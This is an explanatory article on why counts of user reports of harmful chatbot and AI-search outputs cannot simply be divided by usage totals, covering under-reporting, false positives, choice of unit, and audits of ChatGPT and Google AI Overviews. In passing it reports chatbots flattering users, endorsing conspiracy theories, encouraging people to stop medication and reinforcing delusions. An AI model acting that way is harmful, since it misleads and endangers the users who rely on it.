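# How to weigh user reports of harmful AI outputs against total usage

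## What reports and usage totals can each tell us

Chatbots, AI search summaries and similar systems sometimes produce outputs that harm users, or could have harmed them. Some users report these outputs by pressing a thumbs-down button, posting a screenshot or writing to a regulator. A report is a person's claim, made on their own initiative, that an AI system produced a harmful output. Companies tend to respond with a usage total, which is the number of users, conversations, messages or queries among which the harmful outputs occurred.

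Report counts and usage totals usually differ by many orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week. Gizmodo used a freedom-of-information request to obtain a year of complaints about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. There were 93, or roughly one for every ten million weekly users, and some concerned cancelled subscriptions and fake ChatGPT sites.

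Most people want to know the harmful-output rate, which is the share of all uses, counted in a stated unit, in which the system produces a harmful output, whether or not anyone reports it. Dividing reports by total usage gives a different quantity. The harmful-output rate could be ten times as high or a hundred thousand times as high, and the two numbers aren't enough to determine which.

### Harmful outputs and harmful outcomes

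A harmful output is something the system produced, such as a dangerous instruction or a reply that confirms a delusion. A harmful outcome is what happens afterwards in someone's life. In one of the FTC complaints that Gizmodo obtained, ChatGPT gave bad instructions for cleaning a washing machine (the output) and the user ended up with burned skin (the outcome).

An AI system can give bad instructions that the user ignores, and a person can come to harm after a conversation in which the system replied well. Wei and Heim, who study how to design AI incident reporting, define an incident as an event that did or could have caused harm, so a count based on their definition includes both outputs that hurt someone and outputs that didn't.

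Researchers who work from transcripts mostly see outputs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They mainly rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That figure is a rate of risky conversations, and the number of people who ended up with false beliefs could be much smaller.

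Some published percentages describe the state of users rather than AI outputs or their outcomes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT answered them badly, which depends on who judges the responses. The clinicians whom OpenAI asked to rate responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A harmful output can also extend over more than one reply, and OpenAI has described signs of risk that spread across many messages, each of them ordinary when read alone. A harmful-output rate therefore needs a written criterion for harm and a stated unit, such as a reply or a conversation, to be meaningful.

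Reports of outcomes also raise the question of cause. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and adds that these links do not establish that the chatbot caused the events. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have died by suicide that year even if they had never used ChatGPT.

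### The channels

Reports reach the public record, or fail to reach it, by several routes:

- Buttons and forms inside the product. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 products that ask users for feedback and found controls that were hard to discover and unclearly worded. The ratings also track satisfaction more than harm: Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion drew thumbs-up at above the baseline rate.
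- Social media. When OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model in April 2025, users posted examples of it praising conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recount.
- Regulators. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counted about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, in an FTC database.
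- Support groups. The Human Line Project, a group for people who believe that a chatbot damaged their mental health or a relative's, collects accounts through a web form.
- Courts. Digital Trends gives at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o.
- Incident databases, which are public collections of AI harms. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. Both work mostly from news coverage, so an entry usually stands at one or two removes from the person affected. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, contains no child's own account; a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform stands behind each one.

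Medical records are a different kind of source because clinicians write them, whether or not the patient has complained about anything. *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, by the computer scientist Reiter, describes a Danish search of psychiatric notes that found 38 cases of harm from chatbot use. Reiter also points out that many countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, but that no comparable requirement covered chatbots when he wrote.

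One event can produce reports in several channels. A family posts about a death, a newspaper covers it, a lawyer files suit and a database editor logs the coverage. Anyone who adds up these reports counts that death four times.

### Two opposite mistakes

People can mistake vivid reports of harm for a rate, or dismiss them because usage is huge. An exchange in January 2026 came close to including both mistakes. Landymore's *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis* reports that Elon Musk issued a warning about ChatGPT in response to a post that claimed it was linked to at least nine deaths. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "Almost a billion people use it" and that some of them may be in a fragile state. He also promised to keep trying to get it right. Neither the number of deaths nor the number of users shows how often ChatGPT responds dangerously.

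Altman then made much the same kind of argument against Tesla. NDTV quotes him as saying that more than 50 people had died in crashes related to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, with no mention of how far people had driven with it. Cars are the one area where that missing figure is easy to get. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for autonomous vehicles, because companies must report the crashes and the vehicles log the miles. Outsiders mostly have neither harm counts nor usage totals for chatbots.

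Google gave a more careful version of the "it is rare" answer, with a rate, in May 2024, after people shared absurd results from its AI-written search summaries. Google's *AI Overviews* states that the company found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that showed a summary. This figure covers only the violations Google found, and content policy violations are a narrower class than wrong or bad advice. Google did not publish how many summaries it had checked. A rate of one in 7 million would also mean about 140 violations for every billion such queries.

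At a fixed rate of harmful outputs, ten times the usage means ten times the harmful outputs. When usage is high, we should therefore expect some reports even from a fairly safe system, and harm to many people from an unsafe one.

### The reports identity

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that a raw count of incidents mixes together how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. For user reports this becomes a simple product:

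reports = usage total × harmful-output rate × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful output leads to a report through a given channel. It is often far below one because people have many reasons not to report.

Take an invented system with 100 million conversations and 300 reports. Dividing gives 3 reports per million conversations. The harmful-output rate that lies behind them depends entirely on the reporting probability:

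| Reporting probability | Harmful conversations | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 3 per million |
| 5% | 6,000 | 60 per million |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 3,000 per million |

All three rows fit the same 300 reports and the same usage total. Collecting more reports or usage data does not help distinguish between them, because chance variation in a count of 300 is only about 12% either way, while the plausible reporting probabilities in this example differ by a factor of a thousand.

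Dividing reports by total usage gives a lower bound on the rate of harmful outputs, because the number reported cannot exceed the number that occurred. Here the lower bound is 3 per million. It holds only if the reports are genuine, describe outputs that meet the criterion for harm, and come from the same product and period as the usage total, with each harmful conversation counted once. If 40% of the 300 reports turned out to be fakes or duplicates, the lower bound would drop to 1.8 per million.

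User reports are unreliable often enough to matter. In 2024, Google complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots", including some about depression and smoking during pregnancy. The Human Line Project gave researchers 237 submissions. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) kept 185 after removing blank, thin and duplicate ones. They could not verify the remaining accounts, which they present as an early safety signal, and they make no claim about prevalence or cause.

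Mengesha and colleagues found a much steeper drop when they tried to measure how many conversations about suicide or self-harm among US users involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots and self-harm, three individual cases remained, with a harm count of four. They then combined estimates of US users with OpenAI's 0.15% figure and its published test results, and estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in the year.

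Taken literally, that is one recorded harm per million harmful conversations. The ratio doesn't measure how likely a harm is to be reported, because news databases record deaths and injuries, while the 4 million counts bad replies, most of which presumably led to neither. The estimate also takes its failure rates from tests that OpenAI built from deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. So 4 million is probably too high, perhaps by a lot. But even if it is a hundred times too high, there were still about 10,000 bad conversations for each recorded harm.

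A user report can show that a particular kind of failure exists and what it looks like, which the identity leaves out. The complaints about GPT-4o did this even though no one knew how often the failure occurred. The usage total helps establish scale, because once someone has estimated a harmful-output rate by other means, multiplying it by total usage gives the number of harmful outputs.

### When testers find nothing

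Estimating the rate by other means usually involves looking through a number of conversations or test runs, and often the search comes up empty. The rule of three is a quick way to see how much an empty search is worth. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of a harmful output. The chance of seeing none at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set that chance to 5%:

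(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n trials produce no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

A thousand clean trials are thus consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 1,000. That is 3,000 per million, the worst row of the table above, or 300,000 harmful conversations in 100 million. Lowering the bound to 60 per million takes 50,000 clean trials, and lowering it to 3 per million takes a million. To support a claim of "less than one in 7 million" this way, a reviewer would have to check about 21 million search summaries and find no violations.

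The rule assumes that the trials resemble the use in question, that they are independent, and that the reviewer would recognise a harmful output on sight. A thousand rewordings of one prompt are not independent, so they provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

### When the test makes mistakes

Companies and researchers can't read millions of conversations by hand, so they use automated classifiers, which make errors. A false positive is a harmless conversation that the classifier counts as harmful. When harmful conversations are rare, false positives can far outnumber them even if the false-positive rate is low.

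Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 in 100 of those roughly 5,090 flags would be correct. An analyst who counted every flag as a harmful conversation would estimate the rate at about 0.51%, around fifty times the true rate of 0.01%.

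The analyst can subtract the expected false flags, but this requires knowing the false-positive rate very precisely. If the classifier flags 0.51% of harmless conversations and the analyst assumes 0.5%, about 100 false flags remain after the subtraction, and the estimated rate roughly doubles. OpenAI makes the same point about its own mental-health figures, using the analogy of a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and cautions that small differences in measurement can change the published numbers significantly. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false flags but miss more of the conversations it is meant to find.

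Human judgment has the same weakness. If 1 survey respondent in 200 misreads a question about a rare harm and ticks "yes", the survey results will show a rate of at least half a percent, even if almost no one has experienced the harm.

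## How a harmful output becomes a report, or does not

The reporting probability is the product of several probabilities, one for each step between a harmful output and a counted report. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together when they aren't. The user has to notice that something went wrong, judge it a harm rather than a nuisance, and trace it to the chatbot rather than to their own carelessness. They also have to know where to report it and take the trouble to do so. Then whoever receives the report has to keep it and file it under the right kind of harm.

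The table below follows 10,000 harmful outputs through these stages. The percentages are invented for illustration. Each is the chance that a case passes that stage, given that it passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Cases left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices the problem | 50% | 5,000 |
| The user judges it harmful | 50% | 2,500 |
| The user blames the AI system | 60% | 1,500 |
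| The user knows a channel | 40% | 600 |
| The user takes the trouble | 10% | 60 |
| The report survives sorting | 70% | 42 |

None of these stages looks hopeless, but only 42 of the 10,000 harmful outputs end up as usable reports, or about 1 in 240. Halving all six percentages lowers the result to about 1 in 15,000. Guessing the percentages is therefore a poor way to estimate a reporting probability, because modest errors at each stage multiply into a very large one. The stages are more useful for working out where reports are lost.

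### Where reports drop out

A wrong answer is hard to notice when it reads well. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of a coding assistant used inside Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) warn that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect. Such a user has no reason to report the answer until the mistake causes trouble, and perhaps not even then.

Users who do notice a harm may not see the feedback box as the place to report it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. OpenAI had asked for feedback on harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT. But among the 152 respondents who had written comments through the interface, the most common of the listed motives was wanting to contribute to AI development, and the least common was a social or ethical concern.

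Even professionals find it difficult to identify the cause of a harm. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 66.3% of physicians gave uncertainty about the cause as a reason for not reporting a suspected side effect. Someone whose mood got worse over a winter of late-night chatbot conversations has much less information than a physician with a patient's chart.

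Many people also don't know that they can report. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78 people had used none of ChatGPT's feedback features, and the most common reason was that they didn't know about the option (34.6%). The respondents were mostly young and unusually interested in AI, so awareness among ChatGPT users in general could well have been lower.

The effort required also affects whether people report a problem, and there is near-experimental evidence for this. In October 2020 the FTC cut its online complaint form from seven steps to two and reworded the site to stress that complaints help protect other people. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice*, found that completed online complaints rose by 28% in the following month. The number of visitors to the site did not change, so the increase came from more people finishing the form. Some evidence suggested that the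 added complaints concerned milder problems, such as scam calls in which the person lost no money. A company could presumably lower its complaint count by making its report button harder to find, without improving the product.

The share of reports removed during sorting depends heavily on who sorts them and what information they require. Aung and colleagues describe a Brazilian study in which only 4.4% of 999 side-effect reports contained enough information to assess the cause. Several studies in other countries used different criteria and rated between 48% and nearly all of the reports as well documented. A thumbs-down with no comment contains less information than any of these reports, so an analyst who sees only the click can't tell whether the answer was dangerous or just dull.

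### How often chatbot users give feedback

No one appears to have published the share of harmful chatbot answers that users report. The closest data are on ratings of any kind. Nam and colleagues examined nine weeks of activity from a random sample of 372 developers who regularly used Google's coding assistant, covering about 36,000 turns in 6,300 conversations. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, in about 2% of conversations.

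The same developers expressed displeasure far more often than they clicked a rating button. A language model that classified the tone of their follow-up messages marked about 7% of turns, or roughly 2,500, as negative. Even if all 200 ratings had been thumbs-down, there would have been about twelve negative messages for each one. The 0.6% figure shows how rarely people use a button that takes a second to press, but it can't be used as the probability that a harmful output gets reported, because annoyance at broken code isn't harm and professional developers aren't representative of the general public.

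Complaints within the conversation are also common in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, though nobody has a firm figure for them. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in the same collection. The second rate is nearly four times the first, probably mostly because the two papers define and extract feedback differently.

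User ratings tend to be positive. In the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues used, about three quarters of ratings in October and November 2024 were thumbs-up. They caution against comparing frequencies in rated conversations directly with those in general traffic, because the people who rate are self-selected and may rate atypical conversations.

### Under-reporting of side effects and fraud

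Medicine and consumer protection have better evidence on reporting rates, because researchers there can sometimes count cases without relying on reports and then check how many were reported.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), the standard reference for drug side effects, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked for side effects intensively, and calculated the percentage of detected reactions that never reached the official reporting system. The median was 94%. The middle half of the estimates (the interquartile range) ran from 82% to 98%, so the reporting probability there ranged from 2% to 18%.

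Even serious reactions usually went unreported. In five general-practice studies the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. Aung and colleagues note that Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin detaches and the patient may die, while clinicians at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. A single centre can follow its patients more closely than a country can, so the comparison is unfair to Canadian doctors, but it shows how much measured reporting rates can differ for similar harms.

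Two eye-drop products are at the other extreme. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer, compared reports per dose sold with reactions per dose among patients whom the company telephoned three times (*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, 2022). The glaucoma drops had 75 reports for some 195 million daily doses sold, against 94 reactions among 246 telephoned patients. Reports captured about 0.006% of the expected reactions to the glaucoma drops and 0.004% of those to a brand of artificial tears. The samples were small, and patients may not have used every dose sold. The reactions found by telephone were also all mild, mostly stinging or irritation. Few people would report such reactions to a manufacturer, just as few would report a chatbot for a slightly condescending answer.

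Reports over-represent severe and unexpected harms, so they are a poor guide to the typical harm. For the glaucoma drops, 24% of spontaneous reports described moderate or severe reactions, but the telephone follow-up found no reactions of that severity. A quarter of the spontaneous reports concerned effects missing from the product information, compared with 3% in the follow-up.

Much of this research concerns reporting by doctors and pharmacists. Chatbot users are more like patients, and Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies of why patients don't report. The most common reason, found in ten of them, was ignorance, which included not recognising a side effect and not knowing that one could report it. Ignorance affected between 10.8% and 72.6% of patients. Six studies found complacency,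 mostly a belief that any medicine on the market must be safe. Six found that patients put off reporting or thought it took too much time or work. In the three studies that found an effect of education, people with more education were more likely to report. Studies disagreed about whether older or younger patients were more likely to report.

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses FTC-sponsored surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 to measure how often fraud victims complain. In about 45% of cases, the victim had complained to someone beyond family and friends, usually the seller or manufacturer (30%) or a bank or other payment company (12%). Fewer than 3% had complained to any government body. Counting complaints to Better Business Bureaus, private organisations in North America that take complaints about companies, raises the share to 4.8%. This combined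 share ranged from around 20% for debt-relief fraud to less than 1% for fraudulent weight-loss products.

If people harmed by chatbots behave at all similarly, AI companies receive many more complaints than regulators do. The 93 FTC complaints about ChatGPT would then be a small fraction of the number OpenAI has received directly.

Surveys depend on what victims remember and admit. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, counted victims and complaints more directly, using customer lists that law enforcement had obtained for nine companies it had pursued for fraud. The lowest rate was 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims, in a case with over 12 million victims who had lost roughly $40 to $90 each. The highest was 143.8 per 1,000, in a fake business opportunity that cost its 1,801 victims about $2,800 each. Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints, so frauds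 that almost nobody complained about are missing and the true spread is probably wider.

Raval also found that, after controlling for other characteristics of an area, complaints per victim fell by 61% as the share of Black residents rose from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. The raw complaint rate was only slightly higher in heavily Black areas than in areas with few Black residents, but the estimated rate of victimisation was more than three times as high once Raval corrected for who complains.

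### What inflates the count

Each stage so far reduces the number of reports relative to the number of harmful outputs. Other processes increase the number of reports, either by making users more likely to report a harmful output or by adding reports that don't correspond to a separate harmful output.

Publicity mostly raises the probability that a harmful output gets reported. After a news story about chatbots and delusions, readers may recognise something that happened to them months earlier, learn where to report it and feel that someone will listen. Many of their reports will be true, but an analyst who counts them by arrival date will mistake harm that built up over a year for a sudden increase.

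Changes in reporting rules can have the same effect. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen et al., 2026) divides side-effect reports by the number of patients with outpatient prescriptions. The rate rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. The most likely explanation is a European rule, fully in force from November 2017, that required drug companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions as well. Non-serious reports from consumers grew 32.5-fold, while the rates for serious reactions and for reports by physicians stayed roughly stable. Dividing by the number of patients did not remove the jump, because it came from a change in reporting, not use.

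People are also more likely to report a harm when it is new. Aung and colleagues cite figures in which 81.1% of physicians would report a serious, previously unknown reaction to a new drug, compared with 65.2% for a serious reaction that was already known. Three quarters cited a reaction being well known as a reason not to report it. Chatbot users are probably also more likely to screenshot and share the first bizarre answer of a given type than the five-hundredth, even if the system still produces such answers just as often.

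Duplicates are easy to define when one event appears in several channels, but harder when a faulty update gives a thousand users the same bad advice. One fault has then produced a thousand harmful outputs, so someone estimating a rate should count them all, while someone listing faults to repair should merge them.

Fabricated reports have no harmful output behind them. Anyone can edit the text on a web page before taking a screenshot. Google complained about faked screenshots but gave no percentage for them. A real screenshot can also mislead if it leaves out the earlier message that told the chatbot to play a villain. A chatbot's developer can check a report against its own logs if it still has them, but outsiders can't. Regulators don't necessarily check reports, and the FTC describes the consumer reports in its database as unverified.

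Organised campaigns matter most when the count is small. If a forum persuaded 50 members to write to the FTC about ChatGPT, the year's total of 93 complaints would rise by more than half. Identical wording and a sudden burst of complaints are reasons to suspect a campaign, but they don't show that the complaints are false. A support group that helps harmed people file complaints will produce the same pattern.

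Inflation and under-reporting don't reliably cancel out. In the earlier example, 10,000 harmful outputs led to 42 usable reports. If each of those reports appears 1.5 times on average, and 20 fabricated ones get through the sorting, the total is 83. An analyst who knew the exact reporting probability and corrected only for that would estimate almost 20,000 harmful outputs, about twice the real number.

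### Harms that rarely produce a report

Users will almost never report some harmful outputs, most clearly answers that they like. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that tells them their colleagues are plotting against them. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially distorting conversations more favourably than average, which suggests that harmful answers of this kind can get better ratings than harmless ones.

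In other cases the victim never used the system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes how students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app in 2023 to make fake nude images of female classmates from ordinary photographs. The girls had no conversation to rate or account to complain from, and the students who used the app had got what they wanted. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that people have to use ChatGPT to give feedback through its interface, which excludes everyone else affected by its outputs.

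Slow harms are hard to report with a button attached to each reply, because they have no single event to report. A user who looks back over several months may not find one reply that seems bad enough to flag. The same study of incidents involving children includes a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months in a relationship with a persona on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities.

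That boy could not report what had happened to him, and many of the other people worst affected cannot either. A person in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to complain about the chatbot that agrees with it. Young children may not know that anything is wrong and depend on adults to seek help. Reports in these cases usually come from relatives, doctors or lawyers, often long after the conversation and only if someone finds it. The reporting probability may be fairly high for a death that leads to a lawsuit and close to zero for a child who becomes withdrawn and later recovers.

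### Why no single multiplier works

The median for drug side effects implies about 17 cases for every report, and Anderson's figure for fraud implies about 21. Since the two are so close, it is tempting to multiply any count of user reports by 20. The individual measurements behind such averages look very different:

| Harm and reporting channel | Share of cases reported | Cases per report |
|---|---|---|
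| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre (Aung and colleagues) | 71.6% | 1.4 |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada (Aung and colleagues) | 4% | 25 |
| Glaucoma drops, mostly mild reactions (Contreras-Salinas and colleagues) | 0.006% | about 17,000 |
| Fake business opportunity, large losses (Raval) | 14.4% | 7 |
| Mass fraud, small losses (Raval) | 0.035% | about 2,900 |

Chatbot harms are at least as varied as these, and a combined total of reports can mislead even someone who knows the correct average number of harmful outputs per report. Suppose users report 10% of one harm, such as obvious insults, and 0.1% of another, such as gradual encouragement of a false belief. In January the system produces 1,000 of the obvious harms and 100,000 of the gradual ones. Users file 100 reports of each, so there are 200 reports for 101,000 harmful outputs, an average of 505 outputs per report.

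In February the number of reports rises to 300. If the obvious harms doubled, the system produced 102,000 harmful outputs, an increase of 1%. If the gradual harms doubled, it produced 201,000. Multiplying 300 by 505, the previous number of harmful outputs per report, gives 151,500, which is wrong in both cases. The total number of reports can't show which kind of harm doubled.

Separating the reports by kind of harm would solve this invented example, because the two reporting probabilities are known and constant. In practice, reporting probabilities also vary with severity and user group, and from month to month as forms, rules and news coverage change. An analyst would need a reporting probability for the same harm, among similar users, in the same period. The only sound way to get one is to count the harmful outputs independently and see how many led to a report. With that count, the analyst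 no longer needs the multiplier for that period.

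## Which usage total to divide by

To get a rate, an analyst who has counted harmful outputs has to divide the count by a usage total. Users, conversations and replies are all reasonable choices, and they give different rates for the same harm. In an invented example, a million people use a chatbot in one week. They hold 8 million conversations, in which the chatbot writes 40 million replies. Of those replies, 400 are harmful, and they occur in 200 conversations with 100 users.

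| Unit | Harmful | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 400 | 40 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Conversation | 200 | 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| User, over one week | 100 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

All three rates are correct. The gap between the first and the last would widen over a longer period, because more users would receive at least one harmful reply while the rate per reply stayed the same.

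The right unit depends on the question. An engineer comparing two versions of a model on similar traffic can use the rate per reply. A parent deciding whether a child should use the chatbot needs something closer to the risk per user over several months. The rate per reply is also easy to lower by accident. If the chatbot starts ending every answer with a question, and users respond, the number of replies might double. That would halve the rate per reply even though the same 100 users received the same 400 harmful replies.

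Hospitals face the same choice. Santoro lists three units they could count: every output of an AI model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of them in the background, so the same number of injured patients could give a rate per output hundreds of times lower than the rate per stay.

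### ChatGPT users in distress, per user and per message

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress, and gave each estimate in two units:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
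| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users flagged for psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages flagged for it. People in a crisis also send ordinary messages, which add to the message total, while one worrying conversation in a week can be enough to flag the user.

Total traffic data allow a rough estimate of how many messages with signs of psychosis or mania each affected user sent. A Slashdot summary of OpenAI's 2025 usage study gives 2.6 billion messages a day and over 700 million users. If those are weekly users, they sent about 26 messages each per week on average. Then 0.01% of messages is about 1.8 million a week, and 0.07% of users is 490,000 people, so each of these people sent an average of three or four such messages. Because OpenAI rounded the 0.01%, the real average could be from about two to six. The same calculation doesn't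 work for suicide, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure doesn't.

To convert the shares into numbers of people, an analyst needs the total number of users on the same date. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) gives that total for the month. At 800 million, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The Daily Aus published the same two numbers, but described the 1.2 million as users who talk to the chatbot about suicidal ideation. OpenAI counted users who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, so the number who mentioned suicidal thoughts of any kind was probably higher. The three user shares overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

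Using a later user count would give a different answer. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026, mentions 1.2 billion users. 0.15% of that is 1.8 million people, but this estimate holds only if the share stayed the same for a year while the users and the models changed.

A weekly share can't be turned into a yearly number either. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people every week, it would be about 62 million. The actual total is somewhere in between, and finding it would require following users over time.

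To calculate a harmful-output rate for these users, an analyst also needs the share of their conversations that ChatGPT handled badly. For real traffic, OpenAI published only a relative change, an estimated 65% reduction in responses about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its desired behaviour. If 10% of the 1.2 million users had been getting such a response each week, a 65% reduction would leave 3.5%, or 42,000 people, while a starting share of 1% would leave 4,200. Both figures fit what OpenAI published, and an analyst can't use its 91% compliance score to choose between them because that score comes from deliberately difficult test conversations.

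### Google's one in 7 million

Google reported in May 2024 that AI Overviews, its search summaries, had fewer than one content policy violation per 7 million unique queries on which they appeared. Counting only those queries is sensible in one respect, because a search that showed no summary couldn't have shown a bad one. How reassuring the figure is depends mostly on how Google defines "violation" and "unique".

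Google described violations as summaries with information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". It separately discussed odd and inaccurate summaries, including one that suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google called this "less-than-helpful advice" but didn't state whether it counted as a violation. It said its summaries were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web page above the search results, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

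Google didn't define "unique" either, but the usual meaning is that a query counts once, however many people type it. If people typed 7 million different queries a total of 70 million times, and one of those queries led to a violation, the rate per unique query would be 1 in 7 million. The rate per search would be 1 in 70 million if one person typed that query once, and 1 in 7,000 if 10,000 people did.

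Google wrote that the odd results generally came from uncommon searches, and that practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. If violations were also concentrated in rare queries, one in 7 million overstates the rate per search, and Google chose a total that made its results look worse. But a single violation on a common question about medicines could easily push the rate per search above one in 7 million. To find out, Google would need to count how many times people ran each query that produced a violation.

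Two audits from 2026 checked whether the summaries are accurate, which Google's figure left out. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes one that the AI company Oumi carried out for the *New York Times*. Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Of the 1,609 summaries it could assess, about 91% contained the correct answer.

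An error rate of 9% is about 630,000 times a rate of one in 7 million. Both figures can be right, because a wrong date or name doesn't usually violate a content policy, and Oumi tested a newer version of the product almost two years later. Oumi also used quiz questions, which people rarely type into a search engine. Google objected to those questions and to errors in the SimpleQA answers, and The Decoder quotes it as finding "serious holes" in the study. Webb replies that Google's Gemini models, which write the summaries, have scores on SimpleQA within about 3% of their scores on a fact-checked subset that Google prefers. This is a decent answer to the complaint about wrong answer keys but does little to address the one about unrealistic questions, because the subset contains the same kind of question.

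The second audit used searches that were popular at the time. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days, split the resulting summaries into single claims, and checked whether the pages cited in each summary supported them. Their counts give three very different rates for the same problem:

| Unit | Unsupported | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
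| Claims | 10,816 | 98,020 | 11% |
| Summaries with at least one unsupported claim | 4,350 | 7,491 | 58% |
| Searches that led to such a summary | 4,350 | 55,393 | 8% |

A summary contained about 13 claims on average, so there were many chances for at least one to be unsupported. The share drops back down in the last row because only 13.7% of the searches produced a summary.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Most of the unsupported claims were absent from the cited pages, and those pages contradicted only 2.7% of all claims. Xu and colleagues didn't collect the social media and video pages that many summaries cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cite them, the 11% would fall to about 5.3%. The audit therefore gives a fair idea of how often summaries go beyond their sources, but not of how often they harm anyone.

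Choosing the wrong total is just as much of a problem when multiplying an error rate by usage to estimate the number of errors. Search Engine Land multiplied Oumi's 9% by more than 5 trillion Google searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. This assumes that every search shows a summary. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year. At a 9% error rate, that implies 2.5 trillion summaries, or one for every two searches.

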